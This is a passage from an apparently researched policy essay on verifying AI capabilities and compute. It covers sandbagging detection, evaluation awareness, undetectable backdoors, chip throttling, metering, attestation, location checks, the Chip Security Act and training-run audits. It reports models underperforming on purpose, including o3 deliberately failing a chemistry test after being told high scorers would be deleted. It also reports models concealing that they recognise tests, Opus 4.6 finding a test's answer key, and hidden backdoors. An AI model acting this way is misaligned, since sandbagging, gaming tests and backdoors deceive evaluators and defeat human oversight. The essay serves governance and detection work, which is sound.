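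However, the example had to come from the right task. Fine-tuning on other tasks did not reveal abilities that models hid selectively, and training the models not to refuse recovered no hidden abilities. Checking this way whether a weapons ability is really absent would require a correct demonstration of the dangerous work or a close substitute. Taylor and colleagues add that artificially locked models may be easier to unlock than models that underperform for other reasons. They also say that one team and ten models, including a practice round, are too few to give reliable detection rates.

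Later research has not made detection reliable. *Eliciting sandbagged LLM capability via structural interventions on attention-head functional networks* (2026) cites work showing that probes vary from model to model and transfer poorly between types of deception.

Behavioural tests alone may be unable to show that a capability is absent. *What Lies Beyond Perception* (Mahran, 2026) offers a proof based on which inputs a model and its tester can tell apart. If the model can distinguish everything the tester can, it can in principle answer exactly as a weaker model would, leaving the tester no way to separate the two. A weaker model cannot imitate a stronger one in this way, because it must give the same answer to questions it cannot tell apart, and a tester who can tell them apart will notice. A test can therefore establish that a model has at least a given level of discernment, but never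 that it has no more. Mahran concludes that any inability argument based on behaviour alone must assume the model's cooperation.

The proof assumes that the stronger model can compute a perfect imitation, which real models may not be able to do. It also treats a fine-tuned model as a different system, so it does not rule out fine-tuning, the remedy that worked on Cedar.

### Awareness of being tested

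A model that underperforms only on tests needs some way to recognise them. *Evaluation Awareness*, by Joe O'Brien, reports figures from Anthropic's documentation for Claude Opus 4.6. In tests by the UK institute, the model correctly identified evaluations 80% of the time, up from 72% for its predecessor, but mentioned being tested in only 2.3% of interactions, down from 11%. Reading transcripts for such remarks is therefore becoming a worse way to detect that a model recognises a test. *The Evaluation Differential* (2026) gives a rate of about 9% for Opus 4.7 in one evaluation, which may not be comparable with the 2.3% for Opus 4.6.

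It is less clear whether this awareness changes what models do. According to *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026), one group found that adding remarks about being tested to a model's written reasoning, or removing them, had at most small effects on its answers. Another group found that these edits changed how often models acted covertly. Oddly, in an OpenAI study of how well its tests predict real use, models that often reasoned about the test itself heeded warnings more often in real use than in comparable tests.

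Those studies mostly concern conduct rather than ability. The clearest case involving ability is a 2025 experiment by OpenAI and the research group Apollo Research, described by Joe O'Brien. They gave OpenAI's o3 a chemistry test along with a hidden note that high-scoring models would be deleted. The model worked out the right answers and then submitted a failing score. Nobody had told it to preserve itself, but the researchers had supplied the motive. In January 2026 the law firm CMS, summarising a report by the UK institute in *Are AI models deliberately underperforming to evade control* (2026), said there was no evidence yet of models doing this spontaneously. Knowing or guessing that it is being tested can also raise a model's score. In a test of web research, Opus 4.6 guessed which test it was taking and found the answer key.

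### Backdoors that testing cannot find

A dishonest developer can hide a capability behind a backdoor, a concealed rule that changes a model's behaviour when the input contains a secret signal. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser et al., 2022) proved that some backdoors are undetectable in principle. Its results concern classifiers, which sort inputs into categories.

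One theorem covers a tester who can only send inputs and read outputs. Anyone can convert any such model into a backdoored version that this tester cannot feasibly distinguish from the original. The proof relies on digital signatures, which only the holder of a secret key can produce. The other theorem covers a tester who has the architecture, the weights and the training data. A backdoor can be undetectable to this tester too, even if the person planting it follows the prescribed training procedure and tampers only with its random numbers. However, this proof applies only to certain simple learning methods. Both theorems depend on standard assumptions in cryptography.

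*Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) narrows the threat. If an attacker plants a backdoor only by mislabelling some of the training examples, the training procedure learns the secret rule from those examples, so a defender with the weights and equally many labelled examples can learn it too. Experiments on four language models supported this.

That is reassuring to a developer worried about a stranger corrupting its data, but less so to a regulator or rival state that suspects the developer, who also controls the random numbers and can write to the weights directly. Kaneko's proof covers neither kind of tampering, and it assumes that the defender already has examples of inputs that trigger the backdoor. An inspector who fears deliberate cheating therefore needs evidence of how the developer trained the model, as well as tests of the finished model.

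### How much access an outsider needs

Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, sort testers' access into three levels.

| Access | What the tester can do | What it offers on a missing ability |
|---|---|---|
| Queries only (black-box) | Send prompts and read answers, sometimes with the model's reasoning or with refusals removed | Finds abilities that prompting brings out, but cannot exclude hidden ones |
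| Fine-tuning and partial internals (grey-box) | Train on chosen examples and see token probabilities and some internal activity | Often recovers hidden abilities, given good examples of the task |
| Full access (white-box) | Read and alter all internal activity and train towards any objective | Allows the strongest elicitation, but cannot exclude every planted backdoor |

For elicitation, permission to train a model seems to matter more than having its weights. The testers in the auditing game had the weights from the start, but only fine-tuning exposed Cedar. A company can offer fine-tuning through an online interface and keep the weights on its own servers, so outsiders can do much of this work on closed models. Charnock and colleagues warn that testers could still infer details of a model's design from its token probabilities, and that the testers' fine-tuning data or methods for bypassing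 safeguards could help attackers if they leaked.

Testers are often limited more by time than by access. External testers had a week or less with Claude Sonnet 4.5 before its release, whereas under the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, at least 20 business days is appropriate for most evaluations. In the auditing game, 80 person-hours were too few to fine-tune every model on every task. If testing takes longer, however, the developer may change the model before release, and the results will then be for a version that nobody uses.

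Testers also need information from the developer. A list of subjects left out of the training data helps them decide where to look for gaps, and the developer's own results can show whether they elicited less than the model can do. When METR assessed one OpenAI model, the company confirmed that METR's findings did not contradict its internal results, but METR had to take that on trust.

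## Limits built into AI chips

Hidden abilities and planted backdoors make it hard for outsiders to confirm what a model cannot do. A limit built into the chips avoids much of this problem because it restricts the computing power available to any model that runs on them. Most of these chips are graphics processing units (GPUs) designed by Nvidia. Chip limits are blunt, however, because computing power is only a rough guide to ability. Some proposed limits are also much closer to use than others. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) surveys 20 proposed hardware mechanisms and finds that the ones an international treaty would need most are the least developed.

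### Performance fixed at manufacture

The simplest limit is on a chip's speed. The designer disables part of the processor or narrows its connections before sale, and the buyer cannot easily undo the change. An outsider can verify the limit by buying a chip and measuring its speed.

Nvidia has designed several chips to fall just below US export thresholds. In October 2022, the US began requiring a licence to sell chips to China if they exceeded set levels of both processing performance and data transfer speed between chips. Nvidia responded with the H800, a version of its H100 that kept the same processing speed for AI work but exchanged data with other chips at 400 gigabytes per second instead of 900. Slower links matter because large models are trained on many chips that constantly send each other results.

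The H800's limit was permanent, but engineers found ways to work within it. The Chinese company DeepSeek reported training its V3 model on 2,048 H800s, using a design and software adapted to the slower links. On its release in December 2024, V3 scored about as well as leading American models on many tests.

The US dropped the data-speed condition in October 2023, which brought the H800 under the licensing rules. Nvidia's next export chip, the H20, had only about 15% of the H100's processing performance but faster memory. Running a finished model depends heavily on memory speed because the chip must read the weights again for each token it generates, so the H20 was poor for training but quite good for running models. The US began requiring a licence for the H20 too in April 2025, then relented within months.

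By late 2026 the debate had moved to chips that Nvidia had not weakened for export. The Trump administration was allowing sales of the H200 to China case by case, although Eastland reports that Nvidia had stopped those sales. The H200 is a generation behind Nvidia's Blackwell chips. The AI Overwatch Act, part of the same defence package as the Chip Security Act, would block sales of Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months.

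Even a well-chosen threshold applies to one chip at a time. Ansari points out that export controls rely on buyers being unable to get the same computing power by combining weaker chips or renting stronger ones through the cloud, but do nothing to prevent either.

### Throttling while the chip runs

A permanent speed limit slows a chip for every user and every purpose, while throttling slows it only under certain conditions and lets it run at full speed the rest of the time.

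In February 2021, when cryptocurrency miners were buying up graphics cards meant for video games, Nvidia launched the RTX 3060 card with a built-in limit on mining. Mining earns new currency by running the same calculation over and over. The limiter recognised the calculation used to mine the cryptocurrency Ethereum and roughly halved its speed. Nvidia said that the card's software, firmware and chip would check one another so that nobody could remove the limit. A month later, Nvidia accidentally lifted the limit on some cards in a test release of its own software. It brought out a stronger version, but by May 2022 outside programmers had restored full mining speed.

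Nvidia controlled the chip, the firmware and the official software, yet people motivated only by mining income defeated the limiter in little more than a year. A government trying to build a banned model would have far more money and patience. But Nvidia was trying to keep gamers supplied, and a company or state that considered a limit important to national security would presumably devote more resources to it.

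In *Hardware Mechanisms to Dynamically Throttle AI Performance*, Ma and Forzani (2026) of Princeton University propose a throttle that sits in the chip's circuits and has no software interface. It restricts the memory system that feeds the processor. They are mainly concerned with an AI system that misbehaves while it has broad access to the computer it runs on, because such a system might alter any safeguard that software can reach.

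The test used a simulated Nvidia A100, an older data-centre chip, and calculations typical of running large language models. A model first processes the whole prompt at once, then writes the answer token by token. Cutting the chip's large shared cache, a fast store for data in frequent use, to an eighth of its size reduced performance by up to 80% during prompt processing and had almost no effect on writing the answer. Making that cache eight times slower to respond reduced performance by 80% while writing the answer and had almost no effect on prompt processing. Lowering clock speeds could cut performance even further, by 87% in one case, but it slowed everything else on the chip too.

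The added hardware would be small. Ma and Forzani estimate that it needs fewer than about 10,000 flip-flops, circuits that each store one bit. After a change, performance settled within 5,000 to 80,000 clock cycles, which is less than a ten-thousandth of a second on a chip like the A100.

Throttling a chip by 80% makes the same model give the same answers five times more slowly. Ma and Forzani argue that this gives people time to investigate a misbehaving system, or forces the system to use a weaker model that needs less computing. The argument is weaker against someone who owns many chips, because five throttled chips handling separate requests do the work of one at full speed. The throttle also needs a trigger, which could be a detector on the chip or a signed command from a trusted authority, but the detector depends on unfinished research. An inspector could trigger the throttle and measure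 the slowdown, but this would not show that the trigger would work when it was needed. The threat model also excludes tampering with the chip itself.

### A metered allowance

Under metering, a chip counts its operations against an allowance and stops when the allowance runs out, unless the owner obtains a new licence. A regulator could halt a project by declining to renew the licence.

One design, by the researcher Petrie, scatters thousands of small security blocks across the chip. As Ansari describes it, each block controls circuitry the chip needs to work, and has an allowance that falls with every authorised computation. The regulator renews the allowance by issuing a licence signed with a secret key, and the blocks check the signature using a matching public key stored in permanent memory. Each block also generates a random number that the new licence must include, so an owner cannot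 reuse an old licence.

Each block needs fewer than 40,000 transistors. Ten thousand of them would use at most 400 million, or 0.5% of the roughly 80 billion transistors in an H100. With so many copies, disabling a few achieves little. The drawback is that they are spread over the whole surface of the chip, with no single protective barrier around them.

FlexHEG (flexible hardware-enabled guarantee) instead puts all the enforcement in one place, a separate "guarantee processor" that sits beside the AI chip inside a shared tamper-proof enclosure. Every instruction and piece of data entering or leaving the AI chip passes through the guarantee processor, which can count the operations, check them against a rule and block whatever breaks it. Because it also monitors traffic between chips, it can avoid counting the same work twice. Petrie and colleagues recommend building it on open-source security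 designs that anyone can inspect.

One enclosure is easier to protect than 10,000 exposed blocks, but an attacker who breaches it defeats the whole limit. Nobody has published a figure for how much the AI chip would slow down if the guarantee processor handled all its traffic.

The cheapest option is to adapt counters that the H100 already has, which track operations, memory use and power. Ansari considers them the weakest defence against someone determined to cheat, because they were designed to find faults and firmware can access them. They might be adequate for domestic regulation of cooperative cloud companies. An enclosed guarantee processor would suit cases where the owner has a reason to cheat.

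None of the dedicated designs has a working prototype. Ansari cites an estimate by Aarne and colleagues that leading chip firms would need 18 months to four years to develop such mechanisms, and that it would take another four years for enough chips to include them. If the firms started in December 2026, that point would come between mid-2032 and the end of 2034. Until then, developers could keep using chips without meters. Hardware limits are practical partly because few companies can make advanced chips, and Ansari warns that this advantage may fade over about the same period.

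A meter also measures how much computation a chip does, but not its purpose. A thousand chips that each use up an allowance might be training one enormous model or a thousand small ones. Keep the Future Human proposes lists of approved connections between chips, and adding these would cap the number of chips that can work together.

### How attestation works

Most chip limits that outsiders can check remotely depend on attestation, in which a chip produces a signed statement about its hardware and the software it is running.

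1. The manufacturer gives each chip its own secret key, stored where ordinary software cannot read it, and issues a certificate for the matching public key.
2. When the chip starts up, built-in code takes a measurement of each piece of software before running it. The measurement is a hash, a short string of digits calculated from the whole file, and changing even one character of the file produces a different hash.
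3. An outsider sends the chip a random number. The chip signs the number and its measurements together with the secret key. An old statement would contain the wrong number, so the owner cannot send one recorded earlier.
4. The outsider uses the certificate to check that the key belongs to a genuine chip, checks the signature, and compares the measurements with a list of approved software.

If every check passes and nobody has extracted the key, the outsider has good evidence that a genuine chip started up with approved software. Someone still has to examine that software, because the checks don't show whether it is safe or enforces the limit properly.

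CafeF's *Không gắn thiết bị GPS như AirTag* (2026) explains that every Nvidia data-centre GPU receives a digital certificate at manufacture. Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence software already gathers readings such as power use, temperature, configuration and network delay, signs them with the certificate, and sends them to an Nvidia server for checking.

Attestation is also part of confidential computing, which keeps data encrypted or walled off while a chip is processing it, so that not even the owner of the machine can read it. Businesses buy it to protect their data on rented computers, and some versions are already common. It also suits verification, since an inspector wants to check what a chip is doing without learning the owner's secrets. Baker and colleagues think chips could use these features to log traces of their activity for confidential analysis, but they list the software needed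 to do this reliably as an unsolved problem.

### Checking where a chip is

Location checks address smuggling. *Tracking AI Chips* (2026), a report from CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, says AI chips are indisputably reaching unauthorised countries, including China, though nobody knows exactly how many.

Satellite positioning works badly here. Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* explains that GPS signals are too weak to get through data-centre walls and easy to fake. The favoured alternative is to measure delay. A trusted "landmark" server at a known location sends the chip a signal, the chip returns its authenticated identity, and the server times the reply. Nothing travels faster than light, so the chip can be no farther away than light could travel in half that time:

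distance ≤ (speed of light × reply time) ÷ 2

Suppose a server in Kuala Lumpur messages a chip and gets a reply in four thousandths of a second. The chip must be within 600 kilometres, which rules out mainland China, more than 1,500 kilometres away. Each additional thousandth of a second adds 150 kilometres to that limit. A slow network can make a chip in its permitted location seem too far away, but a smuggler cannot make a distant chip reply sooner than light allows. To fake a nearby reply, the smuggler would need the chip's secret key.

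Delay-based location checks can usually identify the country a chip is in, but not the building. CSET puts their accuracy at about 20 miles at best, according to Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026). *Location Verification for AI Chips*, an early proposal from the think tank IAPS, had judged them much less precise than GPS but good enough for export enforcement.

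CSET compared several methods and concluded that a central system of such signals, backed by physical inspections, would be the most robust and feasible, at a manageable but not trivial cost. The system would give investigators leads and make smuggling more expensive, but CSET also says that its significant shortcomings have received too little attention. One shortcoming, ynet's *מה אנבידיה לא מספרת?* (2026) reports, is that the check reveals smuggling only after it has happened and gives nobody the power to switch the chip off. Checks are more likely to deter large operations, because a smuggler supplying a big data centre would have to fake the location of many thousands of chips, as Foundation for American Innovation's *The Chip Security Act* points out. It adds that the checks can run inside the confidential-computing features chips already have.

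A location check becomes a built-in limit if the chip also slows or stops outside an approved area. This is called geofencing, and Semiconductor Engineering's *Location Verification Becomes Much Bigger Concern For Chips* lists it among the main approaches.

When Nvidia introduced its tracking software in December 2025, it told customers that the software had no kill switch, according to Wccftech's *NVIDIA's Latest Software Service Tracks GPU Location* (2025). Customers installed it themselves, mostly by choice, and Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia* reports that Nvidia did not automatically receive their location data. Martin's *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling* (2026) reports that on 30 November 2026 Nvidia said it would make the software, called Fleet Intelligence, compulsory for neoclouds (companies that specialise in renting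 out AI chips) outside the US. Voltgrid News adds that Nvidia gave no start date.

### The Chip Security Act

The Chip Security Act would give such checks legal force. Members of Congress introduced it in May 2025, and The Lobby News' *Chip Security Act* reports that a House committee approved it by 42 votes to 0 on 26 March 2026. In early December 2026 it was still a bill, awaiting the vote on the annual defence package. Eastland notes that Congress has passed that package every year for half a century. Negotiators had not yet published the final text.

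The most detailed recent proposal is *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (Huizenga, 2026), offered to the House defence bill in June. It would give the Commerce Department a year to require a "chip security mechanism" on advanced AI chips sent abroad, though the final text may differ. Periodic inspections of the buyer's site, signed assurances from a trusted US company that controls the chips, and delay-based location checks would all count, so the mechanism need not be in the chip. The requirements would not apply to chips inside the United States, so they would not limit an American developer training a model at home.

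The text also says that it does not direct the department to require features that hinder a chip's functioning, such as a kill switch or geofencing, or location checks that need physical changes to the hardware. Within two years the department would have to study ways of preventing tampering and unauthorised use. If it chose to require any of them, it would have up to two more years to do so. It could also waive the requirements if they overburdened US firms facing enough foreign competition.

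Rehman (2026), a blogger without legal training, objects in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* that the bill's timeline grew longer as it advanced, from a first deadline of 180 days in the 2025 version. Rehman also notes that "periodic" inspections need not be random, and owners who know when inspectors are coming can move chips beforehand. That is a serious weakness if inspections turn out to be the main method.

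People have disagreed throughout about whether the technology is ready. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) reports an interview in which Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman and cosponsor, said Nvidia's representatives had told him privately, "yeah, of course we can do this." They never put it in writing, and Nvidia did not respond to requests for comment. But Nvidia later decided to require its own tracking software, which makes Foster's account easier to believe.

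Supporters also complain that trade associations want tracking "validated at a global deployment scale" before the law takes effect, which would be hard to do without deploying it. The CAIS Action Fund, which campaigns for the bill, says working prototypes of location checks already exist on H100 chips. Hoefer, in *Why Tracking the Location of AI Chips Is a Mirage*, replies that tracking is fragile, costly to trusted US firms and likely to introduce vulnerabilities. Hoefer would rather vet customers and resellers more carefully and monitor cloud services. Governments can do those things alongside location checks, so the objection counts mainly against relying on tracking alone.

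Before the Act was introduced, Reuters' *US lawmaker targets Nvidia chip smuggling* reported that Foster, a former physicist who has designed chips, planned rules to stop unlicensed chips from starting up. The Act does not require this, but ynet reports that Foster plans a stricter bill in early 2027 that would require a chip to have a valid licence to run.

### Kill switches and backdoors

In August 2025, under the title "No backdoors. No kill switches. No spyware.", Nvidia argued that a remote off switch would be a permanent weakness that hackers and hostile states could exploit and customers could not control. The danger is plausible, because if one secret key could stop every chip of a given model, someone who stole it could shut down hospitals, banks and laboratories at the same time.

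Huizenga's text says that the law does not *direct* the department to require a kill switch. The clause does not forbid one, however, so a kill switch remains possible in the future. *The Architecture of AI Leadership*, an analysis of the 2025 draft by the Washington think tank CSIS, interprets that version as more protective, with a ban on features that disable a chip without due process.

To make remote limits less dangerous, Baker and colleagues recommend requiring several parties to approve any enforcement action, so that no single government or company could act alone. A partial throttle also does less damage than a full shutdown if someone triggers it wrongly. Short licences carry a different risk, because a chip that needs regular approval to keep running will also stop if the licensing office makes a mistake or loses its connection.

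China suspects that American chips already contain something of this kind. In July 2025 its internet regulator summoned Nvidia to explain possible backdoors in the H20, and Vietnam Star reports that Chinese officials warned the company against tracking features and "potential backdoors and vulnerabilities". Nvidia denied that its chips had any. Supporters of tracking reply that a delay check reveals only a rough location and leaves the data on the chip private, and Keep the Future Human suggests publishing the monitoring software so that anyone can confirm it collects nothing else. But publishing the software would not show what the chip's circuits do, so China would still be relying on an American company, under American law, for hardware it could not fully inspect.

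### Who verifies the chip

Attestation requires trusting the chip and its maker instead of the developer. An advanced chip has tens of billions of transistors, and a buyer cannot see whether a small group of them does something undocumented. A dishonest maker could therefore build in a secret way for favoured customers to bypass the limit, or a secret way to control everyone else.

Checking a finished chip against its published design is an open research problem. Baker and colleagues describe the task as scanning the chip's physical layout and confirming that it matches the design code from which engineers produced it. Even a perfect match on one chip would be weak evidence about other chips unless inspectors sampled at random from the chips in use.

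The US government is in an easier position than a rival state because it can compel American companies to answer questions. But the signed readings currently go to Nvidia, which profits from the sales it would be policing. To avoid conflicts of interest, CSET recommends that an independent body certified by the Commerce Department run the servers that check location.

Rival states would need hardware that neither side controls. Baker and colleagues call for carefully vetted open-source designs for the security parts of a chip, which leading manufacturers would have to adopt. Older chips that cannot meet the standard might need replacing. Devices outside the chip, including some FlexHEG designs, could avoid part of the cost of replacement, because both sides could inspect a small device and attach it to existing hardware.

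Because physical attacks on secure chips have succeeded, Ansari argues that a treaty should aim for tamper-evident hardware, on which any interference leaves a trace, rather than hardware nobody can break into. The International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear sites, works to a similar standard. Tamper evidence is easier to achieve, but the trace is useful only if someone checks for it, so a limit built into a chip in a foreign data centre would still depend on inspectors being allowed in.

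## Checking how a model was trained and run

If a developer says it trained a model on filtered data with fewer than 10^26 operations, meters and signed statements from chips may one day support part of that claim, but someone must still connect the chips' activity to the resulting model. Nobody outside the company does this now. Ansari points out that the EU, the US and the UK have all relied on developers to report their own computing. None of them has an independent technical way to confirm the figure or detect an omitted training run.

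An acceptable check also has to protect the developer's data, code and weights, so it should show the outsider whether the claim is true and reveal as little else as possible.

### Declared and undeclared work

Baker and colleagues start from a declaration. Anyone who owns or uses thousands of AI chips would state which chips they have and what those chips did, and would submit the weights, data and code to protected machines rather than to inspectors. Checking declared work and ruling out undeclared work then each split in two, so an inspector has four things to establish:

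- The declared work happened as described, so that this code and this data really produced these weights.
- The declared work satisfies the rule. An honest declaration can still fail here, for instance if virology papers slipped past the filter.
- The declared data centres did nothing else on a large scale, such as training a second, unfiltered model.
- Nobody is running a large collection of AI chips that the declaration leaves out.

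A cheat will target whichever of these four the inspector checks least well, so the scheme is roughly as good as its weakest check. Baker and colleagues call each of their six sources of evidence a "layer" because a full version of any one could cover all four without the other five.

| Layer | What it could contribute | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|
| Security features inside chips | Signed records of the code and data each chip ran | Determined attackers can probably defeat current features |
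| Taps on the links between chips | Samples of traffic to compare with the declared work | Nobody knows how to reconstruct a whole job from its traffic |
| Power meters and other sensors, with re-running of declared work | An estimate of total computing, and a test of whether declared results reproduce | Wide margins of error |
| Whistleblowers | Reports from staff who noticed a breach | Loyal or frightened staff |
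| Interviews | Contradictions between people's accounts | Good liars |
| National intelligence | Evidence gathered without the other side's consent | Other countries cannot easily check it |

Records signed by the chips would be the clearest evidence, since they come from the hardware that did the work. Each chip would also keep a count of its records, so the owner could not delete one unnoticed. But Intel reported 55 vulnerabilities found during 2024 in its own and AMD's security technology of this kind, and flaws in a chip's circuits usually last as long as the chip. Baker and colleagues estimate that replacing 4 million H100s would cost about $120 billion, so there is strong reason to look for evidence outside the chip.

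### Re-running parts of the training

Training changes a model's weights through many small updates, and developers save copies of the weights, called checkpoints, along the way. Someone with a checkpoint, the code and the data that came next can repeat that part of the training on similar chips and see whether it produces the following checkpoint. *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023) proposed using this to enforce rules on large training runs. Repeating every run in full is impractical because, as Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud (2023) point out in *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data*, a government would have to spend as much on computing as all the developers combined.

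So the inspector samples. Suppose a share f of the segments between checkpoints is false, and the inspector re-runs k segments picked at random. Each pick misses the false ones with probability 1 − f, so the chance of catching at least one is:

1 − (1 − f)^k

If 5% of the segments are false and the inspector re-runs 60 random segments, the chance of detecting at least one false segment is 1 − 0.95^60, or about 95%. This chance hardly depends on the length of the run, so in a run of 10,000 segments the inspector needs to repeat only 0.6% of the computing.

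The developer must not know in advance which segments the inspector will pick. In *SciCheck* (2026), a scheme for verifying scientific training runs, the developer first combines the hashes of its checkpoints into a single short code and records it publicly. A number generated afterwards, such as the next entry in a public blockchain, then randomly determines which segments are picked. The developer keeps those segments and can delete the rest, which saves a lot of storage.

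Rerunning a training segment rarely reproduces its declared checkpoint exactly, because chips may add numbers in a different order and round differently. The inspector therefore compares the size of the mismatch with how far the weights moved during the segment. The rerun ends close to the declared checkpoint unless the original training used different data.

Random checks are poor at finding a small, concentrated cheat. If only one of the 10,000 segments is false, 60 re-runs have a 0.6% chance of hitting it, and a 95% chance would require 9,500. One false segment may be enough. In Glarou and Jaggi's DETER experiments, retraining on medical text equal to 0.010% of the pretraining data, or one part in 10,000, restored the missing knowledge even in the most resistant model. Because models tend to forget what they saw early on, an inspector could always re-run the final stretch and draw the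 other segments at random. That would push the false segment earlier in training, where it would help the developer less, but would not expose it.

### Proof of training data

Choi and colleagues use the term proof-of-training-data for any procedure by which a developer convinces an outsider that particular data produced a set of weights. They looked for tests that need little enough computation to run on every segment of training, and tried them mainly on a 124-million-parameter copy of GPT-2 whose training was divided into 18 segments.

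Choi and colleagues' main test uses the fact that, for a while after training on a text, a model predicts it better than similar text it has never seen. Each checkpoint should therefore predict data from the segment just before it unusually well, and testing 1% of the data is enough to see the effect. When they joined the start of one run to the end of another, the model's memory of earlier segments ended at the join. When they made fake checkpoints by averaging real ones, the effect was absent.

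A dishonest developer might also start from a finished model and work backwards to invent an innocent-looking training history. To prevent this, Choi and colleagues derive the starting weights and the order of the data from a hash of the dataset. Changing one character of the dataset changes both, so the developer cannot arrange the data to lead to a chosen model. The new tests use about 1.3% as much computing as training.

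Text the developer never mentioned is harder to find, because the inspector does not know what to test for. Choi and colleagues secretly added program code amounting to 5% of one segment's data, and the memory test looked normal. But the weights had moved suspiciously far during that segment, and re-running it exposed the addition. They concede that a modest addition in a few segments would escape detection, as would a backdoor planted by a slight edit to the weights. The defence based on data order also fails for reinforcement learning, where the model generates its training data as it goes. This matters more now than in 2023, because so much of a model's ability comes from later training.

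In *Training Witnesses*, Liu and Sharma (2026) close some of these gaps by recording every update. Their software takes a compact fingerprint of the weights before and after each update, hashes the data used, and chains the records together so that nobody can alter one later. It then replays about 1% of the updates, chosen at random. Each update's starting fingerprint must match the previous update's final one, which makes it very hard to insert extra training between them.

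On a 2-billion-parameter model this slowed training by at most 19% and used at most 11% more memory. It caught added, withheld and substituted text with near certainty at any amount that would meaningfully corrupt a model. But Liu and Sharma spread their simulated cheating evenly over the run. If the software replays 1% of updates, the formula above shows that the chance of detection reaches 95% only when about 300 updates are false, and a single false update has a 99% chance of going undetected.

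Their prototype also runs on the developer's own machines, and it relies on the developer being unable to take apart or imitate a deliberately scrambled program. That assumption is reasonable for a public leaderboard of research models, the use they built it for, but it would be unsafe if the developer were a state.

### Checking a model in use

A developer could pass every test with one model and then serve customers a different one. Baker and colleagues would check this by re-running a random sample of past requests on the declared model and comparing the answers with the originals. An exact match looks achievable if the developer records the random numbers it used, keeps requests in the same batches, does the arithmetic in whole numbers and rounds in an agreed way. Any mismatch not explained by a rare hardware fault would then be suspicious.

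This requires someone to keep users' requests. Storage would add only about 0.01% to the cost of processing them, but privacy is a more serious problem, especially for medical or classified material. The developer could delete the logs after a few days, or keep only a sample that the inspector picks from hashes without seeing the text. Large customers could store their own logs.

### Accounting for the chips

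Spot checks can confirm that declared work took place, but they cannot reveal work that a developer did not declare. To find undeclared work, an inspector can compare how long the chips were busy with how long the declared work should have taken.

Training a standard language model takes roughly six operations per parameter per token, so a model with 500 billion parameters trained on 33 trillion tokens needs about 10^26 operations. A chip rated at 10^15 operations a second, about the speed of an H100, that achieves 40% of that rate in practice completes about 3.1 × 10^21 operations in 90 days (7.8 million seconds). Reaching 10^26 in that time takes about 32,000 such chips, or 69 million chip-hours. If meters show that the site's chips were busy for 100 million chip-hours, the developer has to explain the other 31 million.

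The least certain number in this calculation is the 40% utilisation. Utilisation can be anywhere from under 1% to around 90%, depending on the job, and Baker and colleagues describe about 50% as common in training. A developer that declares 40% but achieves 50% gets a quarter more computation from the same chips, which leaves 2.5 × 10^25 operations unaccounted for. The inspector can assume high utilisation and require the developer to account for all the computation that implies. An honest developer with inefficient software would then fail the test, so Baker and colleagues suggest giving such developers technical help. The inspector also has to watch for padding, such as declaring the same job twice or including calculations whose results the program never uses.

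Power readings give a second estimate of a chip's total operations, which is its energy use multiplied by the number of operations it performs per unit of energy. But this efficiency varies with the type of calculation, the temperature and the chip's wear. When Meta trained its Llama 3 model, training speed varied by 1–2% with the time of day.

Software classifiers can also try to recognise training from patterns in power use and data traffic. Ansari reports that such classifiers identified AI training with 95% accuracy across ten types of model, but nobody has systematically tested them against an owner who disguises the work. They also do worse when a developer splits the training between cloud companies. No published study gives a false alarm rate for classifiers that use power readings alone.

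These methods suit large jobs. At 700 watts each, 32,000 H100s draw about 22 megawatts, which is hard to hide from a power meter. But the fine-tuning attack that O'Brien and colleagues ran on their filtered models took two chips about 17 hours, or 34 chip-hours. A 1% error in accounting for 69 million chip-hours could hide 20,000 attacks of that size. Larger models take more compute to retrain, but an attack is still so small compared with the original training run that compute accounting can check the 10^26 figure in the developer's claim and do almost nothing to protect the filter.

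### Tapping the links between chips

The chips in a training cluster constantly exchange partial results. Unlike a power meter, a tap on the connection between them could copy a random sample of this traffic, including the small programs that run on the chips. An inspector could then re-run a sampled program on trusted hardware and check whether the output matches the tap's recording.

Traffic between servers reaches about 100 gigabytes a second, enough to fill a one-terabyte drive in ten seconds. Traffic between individual chips is at least ten times as fast, and it runs over proprietary hardware, some of it packaged together with the chip. Baker and colleagues think that tapping these links would mean redesigning or replacing them, as the strongest versions of FlexHEG would. Taps between servers are easier to add but miss everything that happens inside a server.

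If the traffic is encrypted, the owner would have to share the key with a device that both sides had secured. Both sides would also have to trust the tap, because a monitoring device is a good place to hide spying equipment. Baker and colleagues propose simple, openly published designs. The owner would scan the devices and take apart a random sample, and the inspectors would check seals for tampering.

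The main unsolved problem is how to analyze captured traffic reliably enough to confirm that a cluster ran only the declared program. In a cruder test that might work sooner, the inspector sends the cluster enough random data to fill most of its memory, then asks for it back. While the cluster holds that data, it has little room for a second model.

### Whistleblowers, interviews and intelligence

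Large training runs involve many people. The technical paper for Llama 3 lists 529 contributors, and Google's paper for Gemini lists 1,254. OpenAI's paper on GPT-4 lists 287, not counting the Microsoft staff who supplied the infrastructure. Someone who wants to break a rule in a run this large has to keep many people quiet or keep them from finding out.

A state could read its employees' messages and follow them home, so an anonymous hotline is not enough. Baker and colleagues sketch a scheme in which the developer would have to send relevant staff on regular visits to a nearby office that the inspectors control. All visits would last equally long, so that their length would not reveal the informers. Each employee would read the part of the declaration that covers their own work, on a screen that neither side's supervisors could see. An engineer unaware of any violation might still notice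 that the declared dataset is not the one the team used.

Paying whistleblowers would help too. The US Securities and Exchange Commission awarded them about $600 million in 2023. Rewards encourage false accusations, so inspectors would pay only after confirming a report independently.

Interviews can get information even from people who do not intend to reveal anything. Inspectors ask several employees the same questions and compare the answers. The questions come from an agreed list, which protects trade secrets. Better lie detectors would make interviews more useful, but Baker and colleagues advise against developing them because governments could abuse them.

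Intelligence agencies can investigate without permission. The International Atomic Energy Agency has often learned of nuclear violations from national intelligence agencies rather than from its own inspectors. But other countries have to trust the intelligence agency's findings, and smaller ones may have no service able to investigate independently.

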